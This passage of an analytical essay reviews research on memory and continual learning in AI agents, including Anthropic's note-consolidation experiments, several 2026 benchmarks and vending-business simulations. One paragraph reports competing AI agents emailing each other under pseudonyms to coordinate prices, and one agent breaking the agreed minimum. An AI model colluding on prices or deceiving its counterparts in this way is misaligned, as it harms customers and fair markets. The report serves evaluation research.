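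More plays did not help the July agents, whose scores were as flat over 30 plays as over 10. Epoch AI later dropped a version with 18 plays because the extra practice made little difference. Agents in ARC-AGI-3 manage with much less experience. The runs Wu retained used 8,256 actions for 25 games, or about 330 per game. More practice may well help models that can learn from it, since people can need dozens of plays to master Earthborne Rangers.

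The agents' notes are a better explanation. Generality Labs, a company that audits benchmarks, reviewed EBR-bench in July and found that agents left contradictions in their notes and often filled them with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. In Continual-ARC, hermes-agent's files held advice too general to use. The anecdotes in EBR-bench were specific enough, but they gave the agent no guidance for next time. The auditors suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping notes in order part of the ability it wants to measure.

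Keeping more of the conversation did not remove the need for good notes. Epoch AI compared condensing the conversation at 250,000 tokens with waiting until it filled about 90% of the model's context. Waiting raised Claude Fable 5's score by 11.9 percentage points, but lowered GPT-5.5's by 13.3 points and those of two versions of Opus by 3 to 4 points each. The ARC-AGI-3 comparison was different because it tested notes against the model's preserved reasoning, but Epoch AI's results show that an agent can have too much history as well as too little.

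Experiments with lessons from other players support the idea that the form of a lesson matters. Epoch AI first gave its agents all the tactical and strategic advice that one experienced player could think of, and they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide that recommended a specific deck and listed steps to follow helped more. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports a similar result on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Gemini 3.7 Flash, given manuals that an agent running on GPT-5.6 had written, scored 96.42, slightly above the human baseline of 95.4. Both results are better evidence that agents can follow instructions than that they can learn from experience, since a sufficiently detailed guide to a game is close to an answer key. They do suggest that an agent could use good notes if it or another agent managed to write them.

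The July agents also varied their decks little during practice, which left them little to write about. Decks fall into 32 broad types, but each model used its most common type in at least half of its practice plays, and in some cases in all of them. An agent that always uses the same type of deck can't discover a better one, however clear the feedback is. But variety alone wasn't enough, since GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8, and Epoch AI still found no sign that either learned from practice.

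Training may also account for part of the difference. Epoch AI took its July results as evidence that models are still limited by what they trained on. It thought companies could probably improve their models' play by training them on similar games, but hadn't made it a priority. ARC has had far more attention. The foundation believes that leading models trained, deliberately or not, on large numbers of puzzles like those in ARC's first two editions. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites a test in which Gemini 3 used ARC's numerical code for colours although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The foundation kept most of the new games hidden, so a model can't have memorised them, but it may have trained on similar ones. A high score would then reflect the model's existing skill at working out such games as well as what it learned about each game while playing.

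## Notes kept by Claude in a long game and in company work

The auditors of EBR-bench suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly. Anthropic has built a feature called *dreaming* that does this for agents running on its model, Claude. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported its launch in May. Between an agent's working sessions, a model rereads the records of earlier sessions and uses them to correct and reorganise the agent's notes.

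In November, Anthropic published experiments on dreaming and on the notes that Claude writes while it works. They cover a long video game, the product-review database from Continual Learning Bench, and large collections of company documents. *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes the experiments in detail. Anthropic chose the tests and ran them on its own models, so the results warrant some caution.

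### Four layers of memory

A session, as Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) defines it, is the transcript of messages and tool calls from one stretch of work. Anthropic counts as memory only what Claude learns from experience and keeps from one session to the next. That leaves out training, anything Claude picks up and uses within a single conversation, and the summaries that let a long conversation continue. 박 (2026), in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, lists four layers:

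- *Transcripts* contain everything the user asked and everything the agent did and saw. In the database job, that means every query and its result.
- *Notes* contain what the agent judged worth keeping, such as the fact that electronics prices are in cents.
- A *wiki* is a set of pages, each about one topic, with links to each other and to the notes.
- *Injected context* is a short text that the harness loads at the start of every session.

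The agent doesn't have to search for the injected text, or even know that there is anything to find. Such text could have helped Openclaw in Continual-ARC, where it almost never opened the right note because nothing pointed to its notes. But injected text takes up space in every session and carries any mistakes into each one. According to Claude Code's documentation, the model also follows longer instruction files less closely. Claude Code therefore loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, which serves as an index to its other memory files.

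Dreaming can change any layer except the transcripts. The newsletter writer kenhuangus, citing Anthropic's documentation, explains that one dream reads an existing memory and 1 to 100 past sessions. It then writes a new version of the memory, merging duplicates and replacing entries that are outdated or that the sessions contradict. The old version stays unchanged, so a developer can compare the two. A dream usually takes from a few minutes to a few tens of minutes.

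ACE, the system of itemised notes described earlier, draws lessons from one attempt at a time, whereas a dream can read many sessions together, including those of different agents. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), this reveals patterns that a single agent can't see, such as recurring mistakes or preferences shared across a team.

The name comes from an analogy with sleep, when the human brain replays some recent experiences and gradually turns them into lasting knowledge. 박 points out that the experiments are not evidence that agents remember the way brains do.

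### 413 files and one badge

In *Pokémon Red*, the player catches and trains creatures and wins badges by beating eight gym leaders. Anthropic gave each Claude model a folder for notes and compared the folders after about 10,000 steps. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, had written ten files and won four badges. InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026) gives the total length of the notes as about 978,000 characters for Sonnet and 43,400 for Fable.

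Sonnet made a file for each battle, each item it picked up and each character it met, as if anything might turn out to be useful. The game changed constantly, so these files kept going out of date, and Sonnet spent more and more of its effort reading and tidying them. Around step 10,000, it began its fourth "main" set of folders. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files, deleted nine and did nothing in the game.

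Fable saved only what the game would not show it again. It left out the player's money and position, which are visible on every turn, and wrote down strategies, plans and tested rules, which don't appear on the screen and which it would otherwise lose. One file at the top listed its current goals, its plans for upcoming gyms and its own rules for using the notes. One folder held routes between places, and another held what it had worked out about the game's mechanics.

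A route to the next town is both specific and useful, unlike hermes-agent's general advice or the anecdotes from EBR-bench.

At least one of Fable's rules looks doubtful, though. It threw seven balls at a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures to catch, and missed every time. It then paused for longer between menu steps, threw again and caught it. Fable recorded a rule to change the rhythm of the button presses after three failures, and noted that this had worked immediately. But catching a Pokémon depends partly on chance, so one success after seven failures is weak evidence that rhythm matters. Fable did record what the rule was based on, so a later reader could judge it.

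The comparison doesn't show how many of the three extra badges came from better notes. More than a year of development separates the two models, and Fable would probably have played better than Sonnet even without notes. Both models may also have learned a lot about such a famous game in training. Giving Fable an empty folder, or Sonnet's folder, would separate the effect of the notes from the effect of the model. Sonnet's 17 idle steps are more direct evidence of the notes' effect, since they show that the notes took time away from the game. A later model, Claude Opus 5.5, also kept a small set of notes about its goals and next steps, revised them as it played, and finished the game.

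### A building on the wrong side of a mountain

Even a small set of notes can contain a mistake that stops an agent's progress. To reach Cerulean City, the player has to cross Mount Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A player who steps off a ledge near the entrance lands back on the road that led to the mountain and can't climb up again.

Claude used a nearby Pokémon Center, a building where players heal their creatures, as its landmark. The building is on the western side of Mount Moon, but at some point Claude wrote down that it was on the eastern side. When Claude next left the building, it concluded that it had already crossed the mountain. It updated its notes to say that it had finished with Mount Moon, and a few steps later it went over the ledge.

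The fall was fast feedback that contradicted the note. But Claude's navigation tool did not show the drop, so Claude needed another explanation for where it was. It decided that it had walked too far west, which let it keep believing that it had crossed the mountain. Kahneman and Klein describe human experts doing much the same.

Anthropic then compared runs with and without a dream. With the false note still in its folder, Claude fell back to the earlier road three times. After the third fall, it wrote that it should stop rather than go round again, but it received an automatic reply telling it to continue. It retreated to Pewter City, the town before the mountain, to heal and buy supplies, and had not reached Cerulean City when the run ended.

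In the other case, Anthropic ran a dream on the folder that contained the mistake. The dreaming model compared the notes with the transcripts, found a discrepancy about the building, and rewrote the note. Claude then walked straight back to Mount Moon and eventually reached Cerulean City.

This is better evidence about notes than the comparison between Sonnet and Fable, because the two cases here differ mainly in the correction. But it is a single example, and Anthropic already knew that the folder contained a serious mistake. To judge how reliable dreaming is, we would also need to know how many false notes it misses and how many true ones it spoils.

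The method also depends on what the transcripts contain. They recorded where Claude had walked, so they could be used to identify a note that misreported the route. They would help less with the rule about catching Magikarp, because that note describes what happened accurately and any mistake would be in what Fable inferred from it. A dream could test the rule only by finding other attempts in the transcripts and comparing how often each rhythm worked.

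### From guesses to tested rules

The database job gives a clearer measure of how much notes help, because it has a stateless baseline. Anthropic started a new session for each question and let the agent carry over only a folder of notes. After answering, the agent learned the correct answer and could write a note for later. A good note-taker could then record a failure, form a theory about its cause, test it, and turn the result into a rule.

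The models got through different amounts of this process:

| Model | What its notes contained |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Scattered files, each with a few untested guesses |
| Opus 4.7 | One reference document that began to separate checked facts from unchecked ones |
| Sonnet 5 | Answers marked as confirmed after grading, and corrections after mistakes |
| Opus 5 | Mostly tested rules with the evidence for them, earlier answers, and warnings about pitfalls |

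Opus 5 was the first to complete the process, and Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 also complete it. According to 박, Opus 5.5 averaged 0.655 per question without memory and 0.838 with it, while Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.644 and 0.833. Opus 5 scored lower without memory, at 0.564, but reached about 0.82 with its notes.

On Continual Learning Bench's normalised scale, the two newest models achieved 53% of the possible improvement and Opus 5 about 60%. Sonnet 4.6 had achieved 43% on this task in Claude Code and 25% with its full history, though those runs used different harnesses. The newest models seem to learn this database considerably better than the models in the original study. They did not learn more than Opus 5, and although their final scores were slightly higher, they also started from higher baselines.

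Sonnet 4.6 often failed to open its notes at all. It read them before answering less than half the time, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times out of ten without any reminder. Anthropic then told Sonnet 4.6 to read its files before each question and to test its theories explicitly. Lorica reports that such instructions raised an older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641, which fits the near doubling that 机器之心 describes for Sonnet 4.6. With notes and good instructions, then, the older model did about as well as Sonnet 5.5 did with no memory. (Part of the improvement may come from more careful work on each question. A stateless agent with the same instruction to test its theories would show how much.)

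More detailed rules could also do harm. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 used their notes well when Anthropic told them only that a memory folder was available. When Anthropic added a rule to record only failures, both lost most of the benefit. This makes sense for database work, because an agent that follows such a rule doesn't save the queries that worked.

Anthropic now tells its leading models only to save a note when someone asks them to remember something or when something is clearly worth remembering, and leaves the rest to them. The agents in Continual-ARC needed much more help, perhaps because they ran on different models. The tasks may also explain the difference, since the name of the correct column is easier to write down than a program that transforms a grid. Anthropic's agents also had a folder obviously meant for notes, which may have helped.

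### Where a wiki beat search

An agent that works for a company can also learn from the documents the company already has. In May 2026, Anthropic bought a software company called Stainless, which had about 350,000 internal files containing some 420 million tokens. Anthropic wrote 25 questions about the files and compared Claude's answers when it searched the files directly with its answers when it consulted a wiki it had built from them in advance.

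Agents running on Opus 5 built the wiki over 128 dreaming sessions. They explored the files, wrote and linked pages, merged duplicates, and checked statements against the original documents. Each session continued from the previous one, and a shared log helped the agents coordinate. The table shows the share of grading criteria that Claude's answers met.

| What Claude could use | Criteria met |
|---|---|
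| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search | 53% |
| Search and the best wiki | 61% |

Even after 128 sessions, the wiki alone was slightly worse than ordinary search. It was most useful as a guide to the files, and using it with search saved about 20,000 tokens per question compared with search alone. Whether this saves more tokens than the 128 sessions used depends on how many questions people later ask. The advantage of eight percentage points comes from only 25 questions.

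The wiki did better on a set of files about company mergers. Anthropic took the files from LAB, a legal work benchmark from Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers. More than half of the 24 questions required information from several documents, and many also required arithmetic or judgment. Claude met 87% of the criteria with the wiki and 73% with search. The wiki's pages already brought related facts together, whereas a search only finds documents that match a query.

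In another LAB task, a search could often find each required fact in a single file, and the wiki gave no clear advantage. In a third, Claude turned ten documents (115 kilobytes) into a wiki of 68 pages (203 kilobytes), so an agent would have had less to read in the originals.

The instructions for building a wiki also mattered. In a simulated acquisition, Claude had to describe the terms of a set of contracts. Several agents wrote to one shared table of terms at the same time and overwrote each other's work, and the resulting brief covered only 41 of the 57 facts on the grading list. Anthropic had Claude review the failures, propose better instructions and rebuild the wiki. Claude worked out that the contract terms were the most important part. Under the new instructions, each contract had its own page, written by one agent that copied the terms word for word. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude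 智能体记忆架构*, reports that coverage rose to 100%. But the second brief was graded against the same list of facts as the first, so the result doesn't show how well the new instructions would work on another acquisition.

In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, Kumar (2026) doubts that such preparation is worth much. Agents at Kumar's company, Hatchery, could search the complete logs of their own past activity, and they matched or beat specialised memory systems on the major memory benchmarks. Kumar reports that dreaming added no benefit beyond the logs when the model was strong. Kumar thinks this is because an agent with a searchable log can wait until it has a question before deciding which details matter.

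Anthropic's results partly support this view. Search did slightly better than the wiki on the Stainless files, and about as well when the answer was in one document. 杨 also reports that Anthropic doesn't expect memory to replace searching the original sessions completely. The merger questions are the main evidence on the other side. (Hatchery is testing its own approach here, just as Anthropic was.)

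These document tests mainly measure recall. The grading lists check whether an answer includes certain facts, and the agent gets no feedback from later events, such as whether a merger worked or a contract term led to a dispute. A new employee who had read every file might still give poor advice about the company's next deal. Some of the merger questions called for judgment, but the wiki may have helped with them just by putting the necessary facts in one place.

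Learning in the database job is closer to the kind Kahneman and Klein describe, because the agent soon finds out whether it understood a column correctly and can then use the tested rule on a different question.

### What customers have measured

Harvey uses Claude agents for long legal drafts and other documents. When Anthropic launched dreaming, it reported that Harvey's completion rates had risen about sixfold in Harvey's own tests. With dreaming, the agents remembered workarounds for problems with file types and particular tools.

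In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't give the original completion rate, the number of tasks or the standard for calling one complete. It also doesn't say whether the earlier agents already had ordinary notes, so the sixfold rise could reflect memory in general as well as dreaming. Since a completion rate can't exceed 100%, the agents must have started at about 17% or less.

Agents that fail so often may be running into the same few obstacles every time. If an agent can't open a certain type of file, it can't complete any task that includes one, and a single saved workaround would make all of those tasks possible. This explanation would fit Anthropic's examples. Saving the workaround would be real learning about a workplace, like learning which column holds the price, but it would not show that the agents had become better at law. To show that, lawyers would have to compare the quality of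 finished documents from agents with and without the memory.

The same announcement mentions other customers, but their results don't measure memory. Wisedocs, for example, reviews documents 50% faster using a separate feature, in which a second model grades the agent's work against written standards. At a conference in May, an Anthropic product manager said that memory had helped the Japanese company Rakuten cut first-attempt mistakes in its internal agents by 90%. Rakuten's agents recorded their mistakes and passed the records on to later attempts. That could be a large practical benefit, but we can't tell from the percentage whether the later tasks were new or how common the mistakes had been.

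An older test at Anthropic separates the effect of memory from the effect of clearing old tool results from the context. *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* describes an internal set of complex search tasks from the time of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Automatic clearing alone improved performance by 29% over the baseline, and clearing combined with a memory folder improved it by 39%. Adding the folder therefore raised performance by about 8% over clearing alone, so most of the improvement came from clearing.

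## Office work and machine learning research over long task sequences

Every question in Continual Learning Bench's database job was about the same tables, but few real jobs are that uniform. In 2026, four research teams gave agents longer or more varied sequences of work. We can't use their results to judge the agents until we know whether the sequences contained anything to learn.

### Related and unrelated tasks

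In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built two kinds of task sequence for coding, web research and language reasoning. In a *compositional* stream, earlier tasks produce something later ones can use, such as part of a solution, a piece of evidence or a working procedure. A *naive* stream does not guarantee this.

The benchmark tracker Wizwand's *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and HumanEval-Pro (1st Pass)* lists the coding scores. An agent without memory averaged 44.8% on both the naive and compositional streams. All seven memory systems scored lower on the naive stream, between 35.4% and 44.5%, but four of them scored higher on the compositional stream. The team's own system, MemProbe, had the best compositional score, 66.7%, and scored 43.1% on the naive stream. It stores past interactions, insights and skills and filters out unreliable ones.

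A system called AWM ranked first of the seven on the naive stream but last on the compositional stream. A researcher who ran only the naive stream would also have concluded that memory is slightly harmful.

If the tasks in a list have nothing in common, even a person with perfect recall will do no better on the last one than a newcomer would. A gain of zero on such a list is therefore weak evidence about the learner. Memory can even lower the score, since irrelevant notes may suggest the wrong approach. Wizwand's *Agent Task Performance on AgentBoard ScienceWorld Naive Stream* reports that, on a naive stream of school science experiments, two of three memory systems lowered one measure of success from 64.4% to about 59%, while the third, MemProbe, raised it to 66.7%.

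Compositional streams have the opposite weakness, because their designers deliberately include reusable pieces. An agent may improve just by copying a function it wrote earlier into a new program. This is more than replay, because the new program is a new task, but it is easier than discovering a regularity that nobody built into the tasks in such a convenient form.

### Thirty simulated workdays

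Some agents learn partly between tasks, for example by tidying their notes overnight, but most benchmarks leave no time for this. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) describes software from Apple that runs ordinary commercial harnesses on a simulated clock. The clock runs at normal speed while the agent works and jumps over evenings and weekends, so simulating 40 calendar days typically takes about six hours.

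The team used it to run part of *MetaClaw* (2026), a benchmark that simulates 30 workdays with 10 to 15 questions a day, or 346 in all. The agent works at a command line on files, configurations and project records, under workplace rules that develop through the user's feedback. The rules carry over from day to day, so learning them can help the agent with later questions. With each new question, the agent also finds out whether it got the previous one right.

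Jung and colleagues compared ten combinations of harness and memory on each of ten models. Claude Code and hermes-agent each ran without memory, with their built-in memory, and with Mem0 or another program, Hindsight, on top of it. Claude Code also ran with GBrain, which consolidates its memories at night. (The tenth combination was Codex with its built-in memory, for which there is no baseline.) Averaging the published scores over the ten models gives:

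| Memory | Claude Code | hermes-agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 50.2% |
| Built-in | 60.6% | 64.6% |
| Built-in and Mem0 | 67.3% | 66.7% |
| Built-in and Hindsight | 66.0% | 64.2% |
| Built-in and GBrain | 66.8% | – |

Every combination with memory beat the same harness without it on every model, by 4.3 to 29.5 percentage points. This consistency is more convincing than any single score, because each combination ran only once per model.

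Even without memory, the baseline agent retains some information. It starts a new session each day, not for each question, so it can use the morning's corrections in the afternoon. It can also search the transcripts of earlier sessions. Gemini 3.7 Flash used 7.6% of its tool calls for this, while the other models used at most 1.6%. Without memory, Gemini scored 73.4% in hermes-agent, close to the best score of any other model with memory. This fits Kumar's argument that a strong model with a searchable log needs little else, though Gemini may just be better at these tasks.

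Jung and colleagues conclude that an added memory system does not reliably beat the harness's own. It scored lower in 11 of 50 comparisons, though two of those losses amount to a single question out of 346. Eight losses came in the 20 comparisons on hermes-agent and only three in the 30 on Claude Code, where an added system usually helped. The added systems make extra model calls to extract and organise memories, so some of their advantage may come from the additional computing.

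Which memory works best also depends on what the agent has to remember. Hermes-agent's built-in skills and notes did well on the workplace rules. On LongMemEval, a test of recalling facts from long conversations, they scored 66 with one model and 51 with another, while Claude Code's memory scored 85 and 91. Hermes-agent's memory has a small size limit and rejects new facts once full. Adding Hindsight, which has no such limit, raised Hermes-agent's scores to 77 and 74.

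### Assignments that unlock one another

Professional work is harder to grade than the questions in MetaClaw. For *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), more than 50 specialists wrote 120 tasks drawn from 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next.

In one task, the agent works for a team whose chips contain an old version of an open-source processor core. It first lists the later bug fixes that affect the team's chips. At the second level, it uses that list to measure the errors in a faulty counter. It then adapts the fixes to the old core, reruns its earlier tests, and prepares a security review. At the fifth and final level, it writes a notice of known faults for customers, reusing tests from the second and fourth levels.

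The designers built the tasks around five kinds of knowledge that an agent might carry forward:

- how to use a tool or carry out a procedure;
- information and files from earlier assignments;
- strategies that worked, and pitfalls to avoid;
- the user's preferences;
- the rules and conventions of the profession.

Specialists also wrote the 16,125 grading criteria, about 27 per level. A second agent checks the work against them, and missing one criterion means failing the level. In the first trial, the agent could submit its work once. In the second trial, if the agent failed, it learned the broad category of what it had missed, but not the specific criterion, and could revise its work once.

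Claude Code with Opus 5 did best of the 17 combinations of model and harness. It passed 42.2% of the 600 levels in the first trial and 47.7% in the second, when it finished 28 of the 120 tasks. The median combination improved by 5.3 percentage points between the trials. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 13.2 points and went from 8 finished tasks to 23.

The median combination passed 62.5% of first levels but reached the end of only 8.3% of tasks. This doesn't necessarily mean that agents forget what they learned at earlier levels, because an agent that fails one level also fails every level after it. In the second trial, Opus 5 passed the first level of 103 tasks, the second level of 68, the third of 47, the fourth of 40 and the fifth of 28. Once it had passed a level, it passed the next one 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of the time, with no steady decline. The drop from 86% at the first level to 66% at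 the second might come from failing to use earlier work, but later levels are also harder by design and have more criteria, and the tasks in which an agent gets far are probably the easier ones.

The pass rates also don't show which of the five kinds of knowledge an agent failed to carry forward. A level can depend on several of them, and an agent can fail it over a detail unrelated to earlier work. An agent with a 98% chance of satisfying each of 27 criteria would pass only 58% of the time if its mistakes were independent. The grading agent also makes mistakes. It agreed with human graders on 96.9% of individual criteria, and if its disagreements with them were independent, more than half of all levels would contain at least one. Many of these disagreements would not change the verdict, because the work would have failed anyway.

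In both trials, the agent could carry notes and skills from one task to the next, so neither is a stateless baseline. Comparing the trials shows how much a hint and a second attempt help. Results also varied by harness. With the same six models, hermes-agent passed an average of 28.2% of levels in the second trial, while OpenClaw passed 16.8%. Better memory could explain the difference, but so could better handling of files and tools.

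### A faster start in machine learning research

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) did run the stateless baseline in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. Their agents built predictive models, such as forecasts of road traffic or electricity use. For most tasks, an agent had 30 minutes to write code, run experiments and submit any number of solutions, and then had to choose one. The version with experience kept its conversation and files from task to task.

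The tasks came in nine families of three to five tasks each. The researchers chose them so that an agent could reuse methods from earlier tasks in a family but not finished solutions. In one artificial family, the same variable always determines which of two formulas applies, but the agent has to work out new formulas for each task. A family of equations includes one that lacks the symmetry found in the others, which tests whether the agent checks an old lesson before using it.

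Three measures separate the effects of experience. The first is the quality of the agent's first working solution. The second measures the search by averaging the quality of the best solution so far over the whole time budget, counting zero until a solution works. The third is the quality of the solution the agent finally chose. Suppose two agents each have 30 minutes. One finds a solution worth 0.80 after 3 minutes, the other finds one worth 0.80 after 12, and neither improves on it. The first agent's search score is 0.80 × 27/30, or 0.72, and the second's is 0.80 × 18/30, or 0.48. The first agent scores 24 points higher on search, although both final solutions are equally good.

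The table gives the average gains over 32 tasks, on a 100-point scale. The averages exclude first tasks, since no agent had any experience to use on them.

| Model | Final score without experience | Gain in first solution | Gain in search | Gain in final solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.0 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +1.8 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |
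| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −1.0 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | +1.3 | +7.5 | −0.9 |

Experience mostly helped the agents reach a first working solution sooner. Kimi K3 reached its first 9.2 minutes earlier, and with solutions of its usual quality, that head start alone would account for nearly all of its search gain. The agents with experience led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through the allotted time, but by only 1.2 at the deadline. When Qin and colleagues started each comparison at the first working solution and subtracted that solution's quality, the gain became negative for all five models, so experience had not made the agents better at improving a solution they already had.

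The smaller gains are uncertain. The researchers repeated the full comparison only for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its search gain varied by up to 7.1 points, more than the gain itself. The final-solution gains varied by at most 0.75, so Sonnet's improvement of 7.6 is probably real. Sonnet also had the lowest score without experience, so it had the most room to improve.

A further experiment tested what the agents were carrying over. On forecasting tasks for energy systems, each agent started afresh but received cards that an agent had written about earlier experiments, with the evidence for each lesson and the conditions under which it might fail. Some agents got cards from related tasks, some from an unrelated family of tasks, and some got none. Compared with unrelated cards, related cards gave three of the four models better first solutions but worse search scores. They gave Sonnet a worse first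 solution but a better search score. For Sonnet and GPT-5.4, related and unrelated cards improved the final solution by about the same amount, compared with no cards. Some of the benefit may therefore come from general good practice, or from being prompted to work more carefully, rather than from knowledge of the particular problem.

Specific lessons could also hold an agent back. Some very detailed cards led Sonnet to keep using a weaker type of model, much as the July agents in EBR-bench mostly kept to one type of deck.

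### What the agents were told

The clearest gains came in MetaClaw, where the tasks shared lasting rules and the agent received a verdict after every question. In Shu and colleagues' coding results, the same memory systems did much better when earlier work was reusable, which shows that shared structure matters in its own right. None of the four studies varied both the structure and the feedback, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

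Qin and colleagues' agents also worked on tasks with a common structure, but their feedback was uneven. They found out at once whether their code ran and could measure a solution on practice data, but they never saw its score on the hidden test. That may be why they learned to produce a working solution quickly but not to choose a better one. The agents with experience were about as likely as the others to pass over their best solution, and some replaced a robust solution with one that merely fitted the practice data well. This would be a case of fractionated expertise, or skill at only some parts of a job. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that 30 minutes was often enough for a good agent to catch up without any experience.

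In *Continual Learning Exam*, the shared structure is mainly within each task. The five assignments about the processor core have much in common, while an accountant's task and a chip engineer's may share little beyond the software they use. *Continual Learning Exam* suggests measuring the value of experience by erasing the agent's memory before each task, but this would measure only what carries over from one profession's task to another's, which may be little. To test whether the work on the bug fixes helped with the security review, researchers would have to erase the memory between levels. They would also have to decide whether the agent may keep its earlier files, because an agent with no memory of writing the list of fixes can still open it.

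## Shops and forecasts, where outcomes come late and are noisy

In most of the experiments so far, the agent soon found out whether it had been right. A shopkeeper who raises a price in March may not see the effect on sales until summer, when a heatwave could explain the change just as well. Delay and noise can also occur separately.

### Fifteen years to compare two sales pitches

*Delay* puts other actions between an action and its outcome. Suppose an agent changes a supplier, a price and an advertisement in one month, and profit falls the next. Even without noise, the agent couldn't tell from one profit figure which change caused the fall. By then, the harness may also have condensed the agent's context and dropped the reasons for the changes. Value estimates like JitRL's credit earlier steps for later results, but they also credit useless steps that happened to come before a good result.

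*Noise* is variation in outcomes that the agent's action did not cause. It makes a single outcome weak evidence about whether the action was good, even when the outcome is immediate and the agent knows which action led to it, as in a hand of poker.

Say an agent can open its messages to customers with either of two pitches. One wins an order 55% of the time and the other 45%, but the agent doesn't know this. It wants a test that would declare two equal pitches different only 5% of the time, and that would detect a real difference of this size 80% of the time (the test's *power*). The usual approximation for the number of trials of each pitch is:

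n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% significance level and the 80% power. That gives 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.01, or about 390 trials of each pitch. If the agent gets one outcome a week, the 780 trials take 15 years.

| Success rates | Trials of each option | Time at one outcome a week |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 21 | 10 months |
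| 60% and 40% | 94 | 3.6 years |
| 55% and 45% | about 390 | 15 years |
| 52.5% and 47.5% | about 1,560 | 60 years |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many trials, so a lone agent can learn about large effects but is unlikely to learn about small ones.

An agent that only has to choose a pitch needs less certainty. If it alternates between two pitches for a year, it has 26 outcomes for each, and the pitch that is ahead will be the better one about three times in four. That is good enough for choosing a pitch if the agent keeps testing, but not for writing a note that one pitch works better, unless the note includes the counts.

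### Getting more out of few outcomes

Copies of an agent can pool their outcomes, so a hundred copies would collect the 780 outcomes in under eight weeks. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, could try this on a small scale. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in company offices, for which agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers. With one outcome a week from each machine, the comparison would still take more than two years.

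Pooling works best when the copies pick their options at random during the same weeks, since a heatwave then affects both options alike. But pooling also makes the lesson less specific. A price that works on average across seven offices may be wrong for one of them, and a local expert would know that particular office.

An earlier signal can sometimes replace a late one. A shop may calculate its profit only once a week, but if 50 people look at a product that week, their decisions to buy or not give 50 outcomes. The comparison then takes about 16 weeks. But the earlier signal has to be consistent with the goal. Discounts increase purchases, so an agent that learned only from purchases would offer more and more discounts, even if profit fell.

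Deliberate experiments help when outcomes come late. If the agent changes one thing at a time, chooses at random when to change it, and records what it did, it can match an outcome to its cause months later. These experiments cost some money because the agent must sometimes use the option that looks worse.

Knowledge from training reduces the number of things an agent has to test. For example, an agent should not need 390 trials to learn that selling goods below cost loses money.

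An agent can also learn more from each attempt. In *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting*, Hu, Van Durme and colleagues (2025) had a model reread failed attempts and work out what else the agent could have achieved. In one example, an agent exploring four rooms failed to pick up a grey key but had seen a grey star on the way. The model wrote directions to the star for the agent to use if someone later asked for it. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, this method raised the average reward by 80% over a basic agent and by 42% over the next best method. The agent reached the goal with 34 of the 40 rewritten directions that the researchers tested.

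The method did less well in a simulated organisation, where the agent had to learn which colleagues held which information. It used about 1.6 fewer messages per question, but Reflexion was slightly more accurate. Rewriting also doesn't correct for noise, because a failure caused by bad luck looks like any other failure.

### A simulated year of vending

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench gives an agent a simulated vending machine business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, in which the agent handles stock, orders, prices, daily fees and supplier negotiations for a simulated year, over many millions of tokens. Some suppliers are adversarial and some deliveries arrive late. Each model's score is its average over five runs.

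Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

A final balance is a good measure of whether an agent can stay organised for a year, which is what the benchmark aims to test, but it doesn't separate learning from general ability.

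A stateless baseline would be hard to interpret here, because an agent that forgot everything would also forget which orders it had paid for. A better test would give the agent a second simulated year in the same market, once with its notes from the first year and once with only its accounts. The difference in performance would show how much the lessons in its notes helped.

### Claude's shop at Anthropic

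Anthropic and Andon Labs also let Claude run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025) covers about a month of the shop's operation, when the agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. It also kept notes, because the full history would not have fitted in its context.

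Claudius lost money, but late and noisy outcomes explain little of the loss. It offered metal cubes below cost without first checking what they cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It could have avoided the first two mistakes by comparing two numbers.

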